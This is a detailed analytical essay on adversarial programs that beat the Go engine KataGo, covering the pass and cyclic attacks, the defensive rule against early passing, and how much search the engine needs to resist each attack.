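White loses only because it stops too early, and could easily save the game by playing on. One more white stone could seal off a pocket of 13 empty points with no black stones inside, which would add 14 points and put White ahead by half a point. Black could then play inside the pocket so that it no longer counted for White, but White can capture any stone Black puts there.

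KataGo's version of these rules partly remedies this by removing any stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory before counting. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. An enclosed region is pass-alive territory if every group around it is pass-alive and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to such a group, which leaves an invader no room to build two eyes.

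White's area in the example fails this test. It is wide open, most of its points are far from any pass-alive white group, and Black could live there if White passed forever. The scattered black stones therefore stay on the board and cancel White's territory. If White had already divided the area into small, secure regions, KataGo's rules would have removed the same stones and White would have won by a huge margin. The adversary therefore needs the victim to pass before its territory is secure in this strict sense. Black's corner does not have to be pass-alive, because it contains no white stones to cancel it.

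### What happened in the games

The adversary trained by Wang and colleagues plays much as Black does in the example. In their illustrative game, it takes the bottom-right corner and leaves stones in the large area KataGo controls at the top left. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game.

After about 20.4 V100 GPU-days of training, the strongest version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. It could win with either colour, often by more than 50 points. It also won on smaller boards, although on those of 12 by 12 and below it sometimes played around the edge instead of mainly in one corner. The average margin kept growing after the win rate neared 100%, which suggests that training was still improving the attack.

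The adversary also became more specialised as it trained. For much of its training, it beat both Latest and checkpoint 127, the older network it first trained against, in over 90% of games. By the end, its win rate against checkpoint 127 had dropped to around 22%. Another adversary, trained only against checkpoint 127, did better against it than against Latest. Both networks evidently tended to pass too early, but in different positions.

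Wang and colleagues examined 250 games to find out why Latest lost. It passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games in the sample. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it would lose by 86.26 if the adversary then passed.

A very high estimate of the victim's chance of winning is reasonable until the victim passes, because a competent player in its place would go on to win. Once it passes, the estimate is wrong because the adversary can end the game at once and win. The network has evaluated a large advantage that still takes more moves to convert into a win as if the win were already secure.

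The adversary's own network made far more accurate predictions. On its second-to-last move, the mean squared error of its prediction was 3.18, against 49,742 for the victim's. If these are errors in the final score, as their size suggests, they correspond to typical errors of about 2 points and 223 points. The adversary predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. A neural network even smaller than KataGo's can therefore learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Latest fails because the games are very different from those it played against itself.

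That explanation seems plausible because in self-play both players fight competently for territory, and neither fills the opponent's area with hopeless stones while walling off one corner. In ordinary games, the search that the policy head imitates would usually recommend a pass only when it was safe. The network could learn a rough rule such as "pass when far ahead and little is left to gain" and almost never lose a game by following it. But this is an interpretation of the failure, since the 250 games show only the network's predictions, not how it arrived at them.

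### Why a little search is enough

The victim's mistake is unusually easy to find by search. The search only has to look two moves ahead, to the victim's pass and then the adversary's, which end the game and replace the value head's estimate with the actual result.

The engine may still pass if it has very few visits. Suppose the policy head gives the pass 90% and one other move 10%, the value head rates every position at 0.99, and the search always answers a pass with a pass. (This ignores the small penalty for untried moves.) The first visit evaluates the current position and the second evaluates the position after the pass, both at 0.99. From the third visit on, the search reaches the end of the game and records a loss, worth 0.

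| Total visits | Visits to the pass | Average for the pass | Visits to the other move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 2 | Pass |
| 12 | 5 | 0.20 | 6 | Other move |
| 16 | 5 | 0.20 | 10 | Other move |

With eight visits, the search has already found the refutation, but the engine still passes because the pass has the most visits. The AlphaZero version that Timbers and colleagues exploited once passed for the same reason. With 16 visits, the better move has more visits than the pass.

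Using 200 visits a move, the adversary won all 160 of its games against Latest, which played without search.

| Victim's visits | Adversary's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-MCTS-S (victim's policy head only) | 100% |
| 8 | A-MCTS-S | 15.3% |
| 8 | A-MCTS-R (victim's search simulated) | 87.8% |
| 16 | A-MCTS-R | 8% |
| 32 or more | Either | No successful attack |

Giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not close the gap when the victim used eight visits, because A-MCTS-S kept using the same wrong prediction of the victim's moves. When the victim used 16 visits, even accurate prediction helped little because the victim seldom made the mistake.

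This adversary trained only against victims that didn't search, so the results don't rule out a stronger pass attack. But such an attack will always depend on the victim missing one of the shortest lines in its search tree. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* likewise says that even a small amount of search stops the pass attack. This adversary therefore stopped winning well before Latest reached the roughly 128 playouts at which it becomes superhuman.

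### The larger claim in the first version

The work's early abstracts had made stronger claims. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an abstract by Wang, Gleave and colleagues for a workshop on machine-learning safety, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". An abstract with the same title, by Wang and colleagues for a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, raised the figure to more than 80%. For that result, KataGo used 64 visits a move.

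The second version, from January 2023, made a much weaker claim for the pass attack, a high win rate only up to eight visits. Its abstract still gave a high win rate against an engine using search, now 77%, but this came from a different program, the cyclic adversary, which won 77.6% of its games against Latest with 2,048 visits. The researchers had changed the adversary, the way it wins and the amount of search the victim uses, so a reader who compares only the abstracts could wrongly conclude that the original attack had become stronger against search.

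The pass attack reportedly won most of its games at 64 visits but later won none at 32, and the change of program does not explain the difference. The November figures may come from another trained network or from a victim with different settings, but it is unclear which, if either, accounts for the gap. The later figures are the ones to use because they cover a range of search settings and show the attack fading as expected from the search rule.

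The early abstracts also described the attack as the first successful one on a Go program at the level of a top professional, but the later appendix supports a lower rating for Latest without search. The result is still remarkable because a program that a novice can defeat won almost every game against a program of weak professional strength, but it doesn't establish a weakness in superhuman play.

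### Simple tricks that needed no training

If the victim only has to pass at the wrong moment, perhaps the adversary didn't need a neural network at all. Wang and colleagues tested this with four short hand-written programs:

- **Edge** plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- **Spiral** fills the same rings in a fixed counterclockwise order.
- **Random** plays any legal move, each with equal probability.
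- **Mirror** reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board, or plays the nearest legal move if the reflected point is taken.

Each program also passes if the victim has just passed and a second pass would win the game.

Edge did best, winning 45% of its games as White against Latest when Latest played without search. None of the four did well once Latest had at least four visits. Checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, was far more vulnerable. Without search, it lost every game to both Edge and Random, which chose its moves at random, but it too became much harder to beat with four visits.

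Most of these wins depended on the komi, White's 6.5-point bonus. If stray stones cancel all the empty territory, the score is little more than a count of stones. Players who alternate moves and capture little have almost the same number of stones, so White wins by roughly the komi, and the hand-written programs almost never won as Black. The trained adversary could win with either colour because it also kept a territory of its own.

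Random moves near the edge are enough to make Latest pass too early in nearly half of the games with the favourable colour. Training made the win almost certain by teaching the adversary when Latest would pass and how to be ahead on the board at that moment. The adversary's success can be explained without a subtle pattern in the arrangement of its stones, although the experiments cannot rule one out.

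### Did KataGo lose on a technicality?

Many Go players were unimpressed. In the most popular comment on a Reddit thread started by xutw21, ThatSpysASpy called the published games unconvincing, pointing out that ordinary scoring removes dead stones and would give KataGo the territory that the researchers had denied it. The commenter guessed that KataGo had trained mainly under human rules, or that its developers had encouraged it to pass when far ahead to avoid annoying human opponents. ThatSpysASpy wrote in a later reply that "The pass is correct".

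In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, another commenter argued that the attack abused a technicality of computer Go, because KataGo plays by the rules people use and would have won under them. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

KellinPelrine raised a more careful doubt in the Reddit thread. When another participant pointed out that KataGo supports Tromp-Taylor rules, KellinPelrine replied that supporting a set of rules does not prove that the network has learned to capture dead stones before passing. If every training game had used a more lenient form of scoring, the network could not have learned that it needed to capture them. The two workshop abstracts do not name Kellin Pelrine, but the later paper lists him as an author and describes him as the team's resident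 Go expert.

Wang and colleagues answer this doubt in an appendix. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network takes the current rules as an input, so it can learn to play differently under each. All of them score the board automatically, without agreement between the players. KataGo also has optional features for games against people, including an output that marks dead stones and a setting that makes it pass when the game seems nearly over. The researchers switched these off. Most of their games used KataGo's command for matches between engines, which doesn't offer such features, and they set the same rules by hand for the rest.

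They also say that their exact rules were at least as common in KataGo's training as any other combination. This is true, but there are so many combinations that even the most common could make up only a small share. Wu estimated privately that these rules made up "a few %" of the training data. The share rises to about 10%, or perhaps 20%, if one includes versions that differ only in details such as the ko rule, which should not matter here.

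The search results are separate evidence that KataGo was not playing by human rules. When KataGo searches, it scores finished games by the rules it has been given. If those had been human rules, the search would have counted two passes as a win and recommended the pass even more strongly. Instead, with a modest amount of search, the same network plays on. The engine's scoring gave the same winner as the referee's, but the network playing without search failed to anticipate that result.

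That refutes the charge that the researchers changed the rules on KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Wu also independently confirmed that the engine was vulnerable to the attack, but his confirmation does not show how much he thought the vulnerability mattered.

The Go players still have a good point, because KataGo had not misjudged which stones were alive or who controlled most of the board, and a human referee would have awarded it the game. It lost because it ended the game too early under a scoring convention that most people never use. The pass attack is sound evidence that a trained network can make a disastrous mistake under its own rules, but poor evidence that KataGo misunderstands some part of Go that people understand. Lan and colleagues were right not to accept it as evidence of such a misunderstanding.

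### A rule against early passing, and a new hole

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could no longer make this mistake. After the search, the modified engine sets the probability of passing to zero unless it has no legal moves or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. KataGo already had a function to identify such territory, based on an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

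The engine is also barred from playing in its own pass-alive territory. Without this second rule, an engine that rated passing as its best move but was not allowed to pass might fill in its own eyes with low-confidence moves until the opponent could capture a group that had been safe.

With the rule in place, the pass adversary lost every game. The paper gives the number of games as 1,600 in one place and 1,000 in another. These losses are the best evidence that the pass itself caused the victim's earlier defeats, because an adversary with some other advantage on the board should have won at least occasionally when its victim played on. The four hand-written programs also lost every game, except for a very occasional win by Mirror.

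The repair seems to weaken the engine slightly. Defended Latest won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary Latest when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two engines roughly equal, and the gap is only around 30 Elo points, but over so many games it is unlikely to be chance alone. The defended engine is also a tiresome opponent, because it keeps playing long after the result is obvious. The rule depends on human knowledge of Go written directly into the program, so it leaves the network's judgement unchanged.

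More seriously, the rule causes a mistake that the ordinary engine does not make. In a seki, passing can be the only good move. The diagram shows an invented example in the bottom-left corner, with X as Black and O as White. The top row and the rightmost column belong to living groups of each colour.

```
  O O O X X X
  X X X O O X
  X X a O O X
  X X b O O X
```

The black stones in the corner and the white stones beside them share the same two liberties, a and b. If Black plays a, both groups are left with only b, and White captures by playing there. If White moves first, Black captures instead. Neither player should play at a or b, and both should pass if nothing else on the board is worth playing. Defended Latest is not allowed to pass, because a and b are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It has to play one of them and lose its stones.

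Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a full-board position in which Black is ahead and it is Black's turn. With 128 visits, the ordinary Latest passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. Defended Latest, also with 128 visits, plays into the seki and loses by 25.5 points. Search cannot prevent this mistake because the engine's code removes the right move after the search finishes.

The adversary that started from an early KataGo network won by exploiting this hole in the defensive rule, so a win over the defended engine could result from a flaw in the rule rather than a weakness in KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues therefore also had to test their next adversary against Latest with the rule switched off.

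## The cyclic attack of 2023

Wang and colleagues repeated their training, applying the rule against early passing at every stage. The new adversary could no longer win by inducing its opponent to pass early. It learned instead to capture large groups, and eventually specialised in groups whose stones form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues call these cyclic groups, and they call the program the cyclic adversary.

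The version of the adversarial program published in January 2023 won over 77% of its games against Latest, a KataGo network, at a superhuman setting. After further training, it won over 97% when Latest used twice as much search.

In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go server's forum, one player wrote that the first version had mostly deserved its harsh reception and called the new attack a redemption story.

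### How a ring can die

In this invented position from the middle of a board, X is Black (the victim) and O is White (the adversary). White's outer wall is assumed to be safe.

```
  . O O O O O O .
  O X X X X X X O
  O X O O O O X O
  O X O . . O X O
  O X O . . O X O
  O X O O O O X O
  O X X X X X X O
  . O O a b c O .
```

The 12 white stones inside the ring look dead because White cannot turn the two-by-two hole in the middle, called a square four, into two eyes even by moving first. But the black ring has no eye either, because white stones fill its interior. The ring's only liberties are a, b and c, so White needs three moves to capture it. Black needs at least four moves to capture the stones inside, so it loses the race even if it moves first. The 36 points inside the outer wall then go to White instead of Black, a swing of 72 points.

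Now suppose that a living black group stands just below b. Black can play b and connect the ring to that group, making the ring safe. The white stones inside are then dead, even though nothing inside the ring has changed. A player who judges the inner stones dead from their shape alone will usually be right, but in this kind of position they are dead only if the ring can survive.

Large rings are rare in ordinary play. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's author David Wu estimated that rings not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

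The adversary has to produce this rare shape on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe how it sets up a small group for the victim to enclose, surrounds the enclosing ring from outside, and makes the ring's capture certain before the victim defends. Meanwhile, the adversary must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. One player in the forum thread killed a large group of a KataGo bot's stones and still lost. A later post reported a win by the same method against a bot with 50 playouts a move. That is too little search for a superhuman opponent, but the game used Japanese rules, under which players remove dead stones before counting.

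### One game, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one typical game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a 6 dan expert. The adversary, an earlier version with 600 visits a move, plays White. Defended Latest plays Black with 1,600 visits a move.

White's opening moves are poor by normal standards, and by move 9 Black estimates its winning chances at above 90%. Pelrine considers this reasonable, since a human in Black's position in a high-level match would also have a large advantage. The estimate is wrong only because it depends on Black continuing to play competently.

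At move 20, White begins to build a square-four group, which most players would also judge dead, in one quarter of the board. The adversary does this consistently across games. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that these low moves help the attack because Black becomes so strong in the centre that it can ignore several white moves there without apparent risk. White can later use such moves to finish surrounding Black's stones.

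White starts to use its "dead" stones at move 74. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds the black stones in the top left and gets Black to join them into a ring with no link to its other groups. A human would notice that a large group without two eyes was running out of ways to escape. Black is so far ahead that it could play a defensive move or two and keep its lead, even if they turned out to be unnecessary.

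Black's last chance to save the ring comes at move 189, and saving it would still win the game by a huge margin. The moves that work are straightforward, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months, or even less, might find one. Black plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover from the loss, and White wins by 83.5 points.

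The engine's estimates usually give no useful warning of the capture. Wang and colleagues report that the victim's estimate of its winning chances is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. FAR AI gives an example in which the ordinary Latest, with 4,096 visits, plays White against the longer-trained adversary.

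| Move | White's estimate of its winning chances |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captures the group at move 273 and wins by 140.5 points. Such swings can be legitimate in a complicated fight, and one in the January paper occurred during a ko. But the adversary's own estimates in that paper changed much more slowly and were less confident.

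Wang and colleagues also measured the estimates over many games, using cross-entropy loss. If a forecaster gives probability q to the result that actually happens, the loss is

$$-\ln q$$

Latest played with 1,600 visits against the adversary with 200. Its forecasts of the winner were scored by log loss, which is about 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and about 4.6 for a forecast of 99% for the wrong player. In the games that Latest lost, its log loss stayed high for most of the game and fell only near the end. Latest lost most of the games it played against the adversary, so its confidence was wrong on average, not only in the games it lost.

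### How the strategy developed

The adversary learned this plan on its own, after going through cruder ones. To trace its development, an expert on the team sampled five games against each of four victims at intervals of roughly a tenth of the training run. Checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest played without search, and the fourth victim was Latest with 4,096 visits. All four had the rule against early passing.

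In every win the expert analysed against these victims, the adversary made a key capture that the victim had misjudged. The victim never lost these games simply by playing too cautiously with a big lead.

Early in training, the adversary beat checkpoint 39 regularly but improved only slowly against the others. The expert found no consistent plan in its wins. Early KataGo networks without search apparently misjudge liberties in many kinds of position, so an opponent can beat them in many ways.

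By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, and its games followed a pattern. It led the victim to build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. The group usually did not form a ring. Often, when the group had two liberties left, the victim filled one to keep two parts of it connected, and the adversary captured the group by taking the other.

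In one such game, Defended Latest, playing Black, could have given up a few stones at the bottom of the board to secure its main group. It made a different move, which left its entire right side open to capture on the next turn. The players then exchanged several moves on the left, but Black missed each further chance to escape and lost everything on the right.

FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes a later adversary that won in much the same way against a retrained KataGo network playing with 512 visits. The adversary threatened to split the victim's stones, and the victim connected them twice, each time reducing the group's liberties. The victim then made one more mistake, and the adversary captured the whole group.

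The strategy the adversary used at 220 million training steps had serious drawbacks. It gave up most of the board to set up its target, and it won almost no games against Latest with 4,096 visits. Its results also got worse against checkpoint 39, the weakest victim. The expert doubts that checkpoint 39 judged the positions any better. When far ahead, checkpoint 39 often captured stones in atari and made other simple defensive moves, even when moves elsewhere would have gained more points. Some of these captures happened to save the large group. Human beginners also play this way because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. The adversary still won a fair number of games against checkpoint 39, which suggests that the network wasn't defending the group on purpose.

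From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. They worked very well against checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, but until nearly 500 million steps the adversary struggled against victims that searched. The expert explains this by moves-to-capture, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture of its group. In most wins at 220 million steps, the victim could save its group until the moment of capture, so even a short search had a good chance of finding the danger. Successful attacks on Latest with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the fatal mistake and the capture. Near the end of training, the adversary began to build rings with longer delays before the capture and to win consistently against victims that searched more.

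The curriculum probably explains much of this change. By 498 million steps, the adversary had faced victims with up to 256 visits a move. Over the remaining 47 million steps, the victims' search rose to 131,072 visits, so a trap that a short search could find would have won fewer and fewer games. But no one has trained a comparison adversary for the same number of steps without those late stages, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

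### How often it wins

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these games.

| Adversary | Victim | Victim's visits | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, 498 million steps | Defended Latest | 1 | 547 of 548 | 99.8% |
| January 2023, 498 million steps | Defended Latest | 2,048 | 398 of 548 | 72.6% |
| January 2023, 498 million steps | Latest | 1 | 500 of 500 | 100% |
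| January 2023, 498 million steps | Latest | 2,048 | 388 of 500 | 77.6% |
| Trained further, 545 million steps | Defended Latest | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Trained further, 545 million steps | Defended Latest | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Trained further, 545 million steps | Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

The most important result is in the last line, where the victim could pass. The adversary had trained against Defended Latest, whose rule against passing makes it blunder in seki positions. If the cyclic adversary had depended on that flaw, its win rate should have dropped sharply without the rule, but it was slightly higher at both 2,048 and 4,096 visits. Chance could explain these small differences. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the defensive rule was causing the defeats.

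The pass attack cannot explain the result either, because that attack stopped working well below 4,096 visits. The 973 wins therefore came against KataGo as its developers released it, playing at a superhuman setting under rules it had trained on. With a sample this large, the true win rate is unlikely to be below about 96%.

The capture usually decides the game by a wide margin. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight wins against Defended Latest with 4,096 visits, by 47.5 to 133.5 points. These games are long (347 to 500 moves) because the defended engine has to keep playing after its position is hopeless.

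After about 750 V100 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against Defended Latest at 4,096 visits, and after about 1,206 it won 94%. Another thousand or so GPU-days raised this only to 95.7%, though this later training targeted victims that search much more. The whole run used about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train Latest.

Wang and colleagues argue that the cyclic attack stands out among the known weaknesses of Go engines because it works on top engines even when they search heavily, gains enough to win the game, and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. The adversary can build its trap in many positions, so changing one opening move would not protect the victim the way it could against a losing joseki.

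### Small boards and other KataGo networks

The adversary also trained on smaller boards, which makes it possible to check whether the rings cause its wins. Against Latest with 8,192 visits, it won only on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, the same sizes on which it builds rings. If it had some other advantage over KataGo, it should have won at least occasionally on the smaller boards.

The adversary's failure on small boards is more likely due to lack of room than lack of practice. The invented ring above, with its outer wall, covers an area of 8 by 8 points, which leaves only 17 points for everything else on a 9-by-9 board. Lack of practice is also possible, because only 11% of the adversary's training games took place on boards smaller than 12 by 12. But the 9-by-9 and 12-by-12 boards each made up 4% of the games, and of these two sizes the adversary won only on 12-by-12, although a configuration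 error gave it the wrong komi on 9-by-9 boards during training.

Results against other KataGo networks are less consistent. Wang and colleagues concluded, partly from the finished adversary's poor results against checkpoint 39, that different checkpoints have different vulnerabilities. This is true of the early tricks, but the evidence is weaker for rings. Checkpoint 39 tends to make unnecessary defensive moves, which could protect it even if it misjudges rings just as badly.

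The longer-trained adversary also won all 50 of its games against a 60-block KataGo network from December 2022, which played with 200 visits a move. That network was larger and newer than Latest, and the adversary had never trained against it. With 50 wins in 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate extends down to about 93%. The attack transferred better to this stronger network than to the weak checkpoint 39, presumably because strong networks waste fewer moves on defence when they are ahead.

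### A weak player and its defeats

Despite its success against KataGo, the cyclic adversary is a beginner by human standards. It was ranked 17 kyu and lost twice to Tony Wang, a novice on the research team. Wang had also beaten the January version, by 68.5 and 43.5 points. His average margin was 56 points against that version and 51 against the longer-trained one, but he played only two games against each, so the difference means little. There is therefore no sign that the extra training made the adversary much better at ordinary Go, although it won far more often against KataGo.

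The cyclic adversary plays better than the pass adversary. Wang beat the latter by 253.5 and 314.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. This makes sense because the pass adversary can leave hopeless stones all over the board and wait, while the cyclic adversary has to surround a group, win a capturing race and keep some territory of its own.

The adversary gives up so much for the capture that it loses to KataGo by a wide margin when the capture fails. FAR AI lists two such losses at 4,096 visits, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Pelrine examined ten games that the January version of the adversary lost to Defended Latest with 1,600 visits. In every game the victim had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, which its network probably treats the same way. The adversary had therefore set up the attack each time but failed to finish it.

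In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but let the victim save it. Some of these mistakes came from its inaccurate model of the victim, which predicted that the victim would leave the ring undefended and that the capture could wait. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move in these cases. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself to some extent, or be too weak at Go to finish off a winning position.

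In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. The victim escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. It may have detected the danger, but Pelrine points out that most of these moves are also normal ways to finish a game with a large lead. Some of the escapes may therefore have been as accidental as those of checkpoint 39.

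## How much search the cyclic attack survives

An engine with unlimited search could play out every line to the end of the game, so its network's estimates would no longer matter and it would never lose a ring that it could save. No computer can do this on a 19-by-19 board, so the practical question is how many of these mistakes a feasible search removes. At 4,096 visits a move, Latest is far above human strength and still loses 97.3% of its games to the cyclic adversary.

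### From four thousand visits to ten million

Wang and colleagues raised Latest's search to a million visits a move and then to ten million, while the adversary stayed at 600.

| Latest's visits | Search threads | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6% to 91.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,024 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5% to 83.8% |

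The drop between 4,096 visits and a million is too large to be chance. The further drop at ten million may well be chance, because with 50 games at each setting, a gap of ten points or more would appear over a quarter of the time even if the true win rates were equal. But the interval for the adversary's win rate at ten million visits lies entirely above 50%, so Latest almost certainly still loses most of its games there. An appendix gives the adversary's win rate at this setting as 76.7%, which is not a possible result from 50 games, so it presumably comes from another batch. It lies well inside the interval.

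For a fixed number of visits, using more search threads tends to weaken the engine. The threads search the tree at the same time, so each has to choose its path before the others' latest evaluations arrive. This makes the larger settings slightly weaker than their visit counts suggest. Wang and colleagues accepted this because the games would otherwise have taken too long. The jump to 1,024 threads may account for some of the disappointing return on the last tenfold increase in visits.

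Ten million visits a move is far more than anyone uses in ordinary play. ELF OpenGo used 80,000, less than a hundredth as many, when it beat four top professionals. Wang and colleagues estimate that a search of ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Speeds listed in the forum thread *KataGo speeds of different hardwares* roughly agree. Two older graphics cards reach about 3,000 visits a second with a 40-block network, or 56 minutes for ten million visits. A newer card running a newer network reaches 6,500 a second, or 26 minutes. The wins that FAR AI publishes for this setting last 306 to 384 moves, so at an hour a move Latest would need about a week to play one of these games.

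Search normally adds a lot of strength. In the rating chain used to estimate Latest's strength, a fiftyfold increase in visits added about 834 Elo points to the 2019 KataGo's rating, or roughly 490 per tenfold increase. Latest gained less from search against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% after a further tenfold increase. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of 623, 263 and 164 points. Latest therefore gained 360 points between 4,096 visits and a million, about 150 per tenfold increase, and about 100 more from the final tenfold increase.

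Tseng and colleagues, who in 2024 found cyclic attacks that beat retrained engines at 65,536 visits, propose a similar test. They measure how fast an engine's win rate rises as its search increases, both against an attacker and against a copy of the engine whose search stays fixed. A much slower rise against the attacker indicates a weakness that search does not correct efficiently. Latest appears to have such a weakness. The figure of 490 is an extrapolation, and ordinary gains from search may shrink at very high settings. But even if Latest's true win rate at a million visits is at the most favourable end of the interval, it gained only about 200 points for each tenfold increase in search.

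### The victim's last chance

The adversary wins less often against heavier search, but this alone doesn't show that search helps Latest judge rings better. The adversary's A-MCTS-S search predicts replies from the victim's policy head, and these predictions get less accurate as the victim searches more. A victim that searches more also differs more from those the adversary trained against, which used at most 131,072 visits. Or, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the victim may simply form fewer rings without judging them any better.

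To remove these influences, they tested the engine on fixed positions from ten games that the adversary had won, with the ring already on the board and no adversary playing. According to FAR AI's records, the victim in those games was Defended Latest with 1,600 visits, and the adversary was the January 2023 version, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits.

In each game, a Go expert on the team looked for the last position from which the victim could still win if both sides played perfectly. The expert chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. Many Go positions also allow a strong threat that the opponent has to answer but that leaves the main problem unchanged, so an engine can postpone its mistake without solving the problem. The researchers then gave the engine more visits and recorded which move it ranked first.

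| Visits | Saving move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search clearly helps in these positions, and the other explanations for the falling win rate can't account for the improvement. At 3,000 visits a second, 500,000 visits take just under three minutes, which a patient player could wait. The improvement isn't perfectly steady. In one position the engine ranked a saving move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a saving one again at 250,000. The success rate is also uncertain with only ten hand-picked positions, since eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

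Wang and colleagues got a very different result with a second set of positions. They took five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits a move, again found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and gave it a billion visits there. It chose a losing move in all five. At 3,000 visits a second, each search would take almost four days. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times what engines use in typical tournaments against each other.

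In the first set, increasing the search about 300-fold, to 500,000 visits, corrected eight of ten mistakes. In the second, increasing it 1,000-fold, to a billion visits, corrected none of five. The samples are small, and the second result is compatible with a billion visits correcting up to about half of such positions. The researchers also selected the sets differently. A position entered the second set only if a million visits had already failed in the game, which excluded most mistakes that 500,000 visits can correct. Together, the sets show that more search corrects many of the engine's mistakes, but that the adversary can produce others that no practical amount of search would correct.

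### Longer traps

One difference between easy and hard positions is how far ahead the engine has to look. Wang and colleagues measured this by moves-to-capture, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to save the game until the capture. They assumed the fastest possible capture, because in a real game the adversary may delay once the ring cannot escape, or the victim may resign. They included moves that postponed the capture only if the victim had actually played them, since those moves could have affected its search.

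They applied this measure to 25 randomly chosen adversary wins against victims with weaker search and 25 against Latest with ten million visits. (They replaced one game that involved a very complicated triple ko.)

| | Weaker search | Ten million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves-to-capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Shortest traps | 3 moves, in six games | None below 5 moves |

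If the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.0143). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the two groups of victims also faced different adversaries. The January version played the weaker searchers, while the finished version played Latest with ten million visits. Wang and colleagues think the adversary learned to prefer longer traps during its later training against heavy search, which is consistent with how its games changed over the training run. But the sample contains only games the adversary won, and a victim with ten million visits would tend to escape short traps, which would keep those games out of the sample.

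Wang and colleagues say that this selection cannot have had a substantial effect, because the adversary won 76.7% of its games at ten million visits. But the effect could be larger than they allow. If stronger search had saved the victim in the six games with three-move traps, about a quarter of the weaker-search group, the mean of the remaining 19 games would be 7.42 instead of 6.36. That increase alone would account for half of the observed difference.

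However much selection contributed, the extra training greatly increased the amount of search the attack could withstand. The January version won 77.6% of its games when Latest used 2,048 visits, while the finished version won 72% when Latest used nearly 5,000 times as many.

### Why two more moves can cost so much

A trap that closes in five moves instead of three is harder for the engine's search to find because the network guiding the search rates the ring as safe. A person who notices that the ring is short of liberties probably wouldn't find the longer trap much harder to see.

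Suppose, in an invented example, that the victim has just made its fatal mistake inside the search tree. The value head rates every position at 0.99 for the victim until the capture. The policy head gives each move the adversary needs a probability of 2%. The victim has two plausible replies at each of its turns, and neither saves the ring.

While all moves look equally good, the selection rule spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If a capture is one move away and that move has a probability of 2%, it therefore takes about 50 visits to reach it. If the capture takes three moves, the search has to find one 2% move, then refute both of the victim's replies, each of which requires finding another 2% move. This takes 50 × 2 × 50, or 5,000 visits. Refuting only one reply achieves little, because the search then moves its visits to the other reply, which still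 has an estimate of 0.99.

| Moves from the mistake to the capture | Visits needed to expose the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 50 million |

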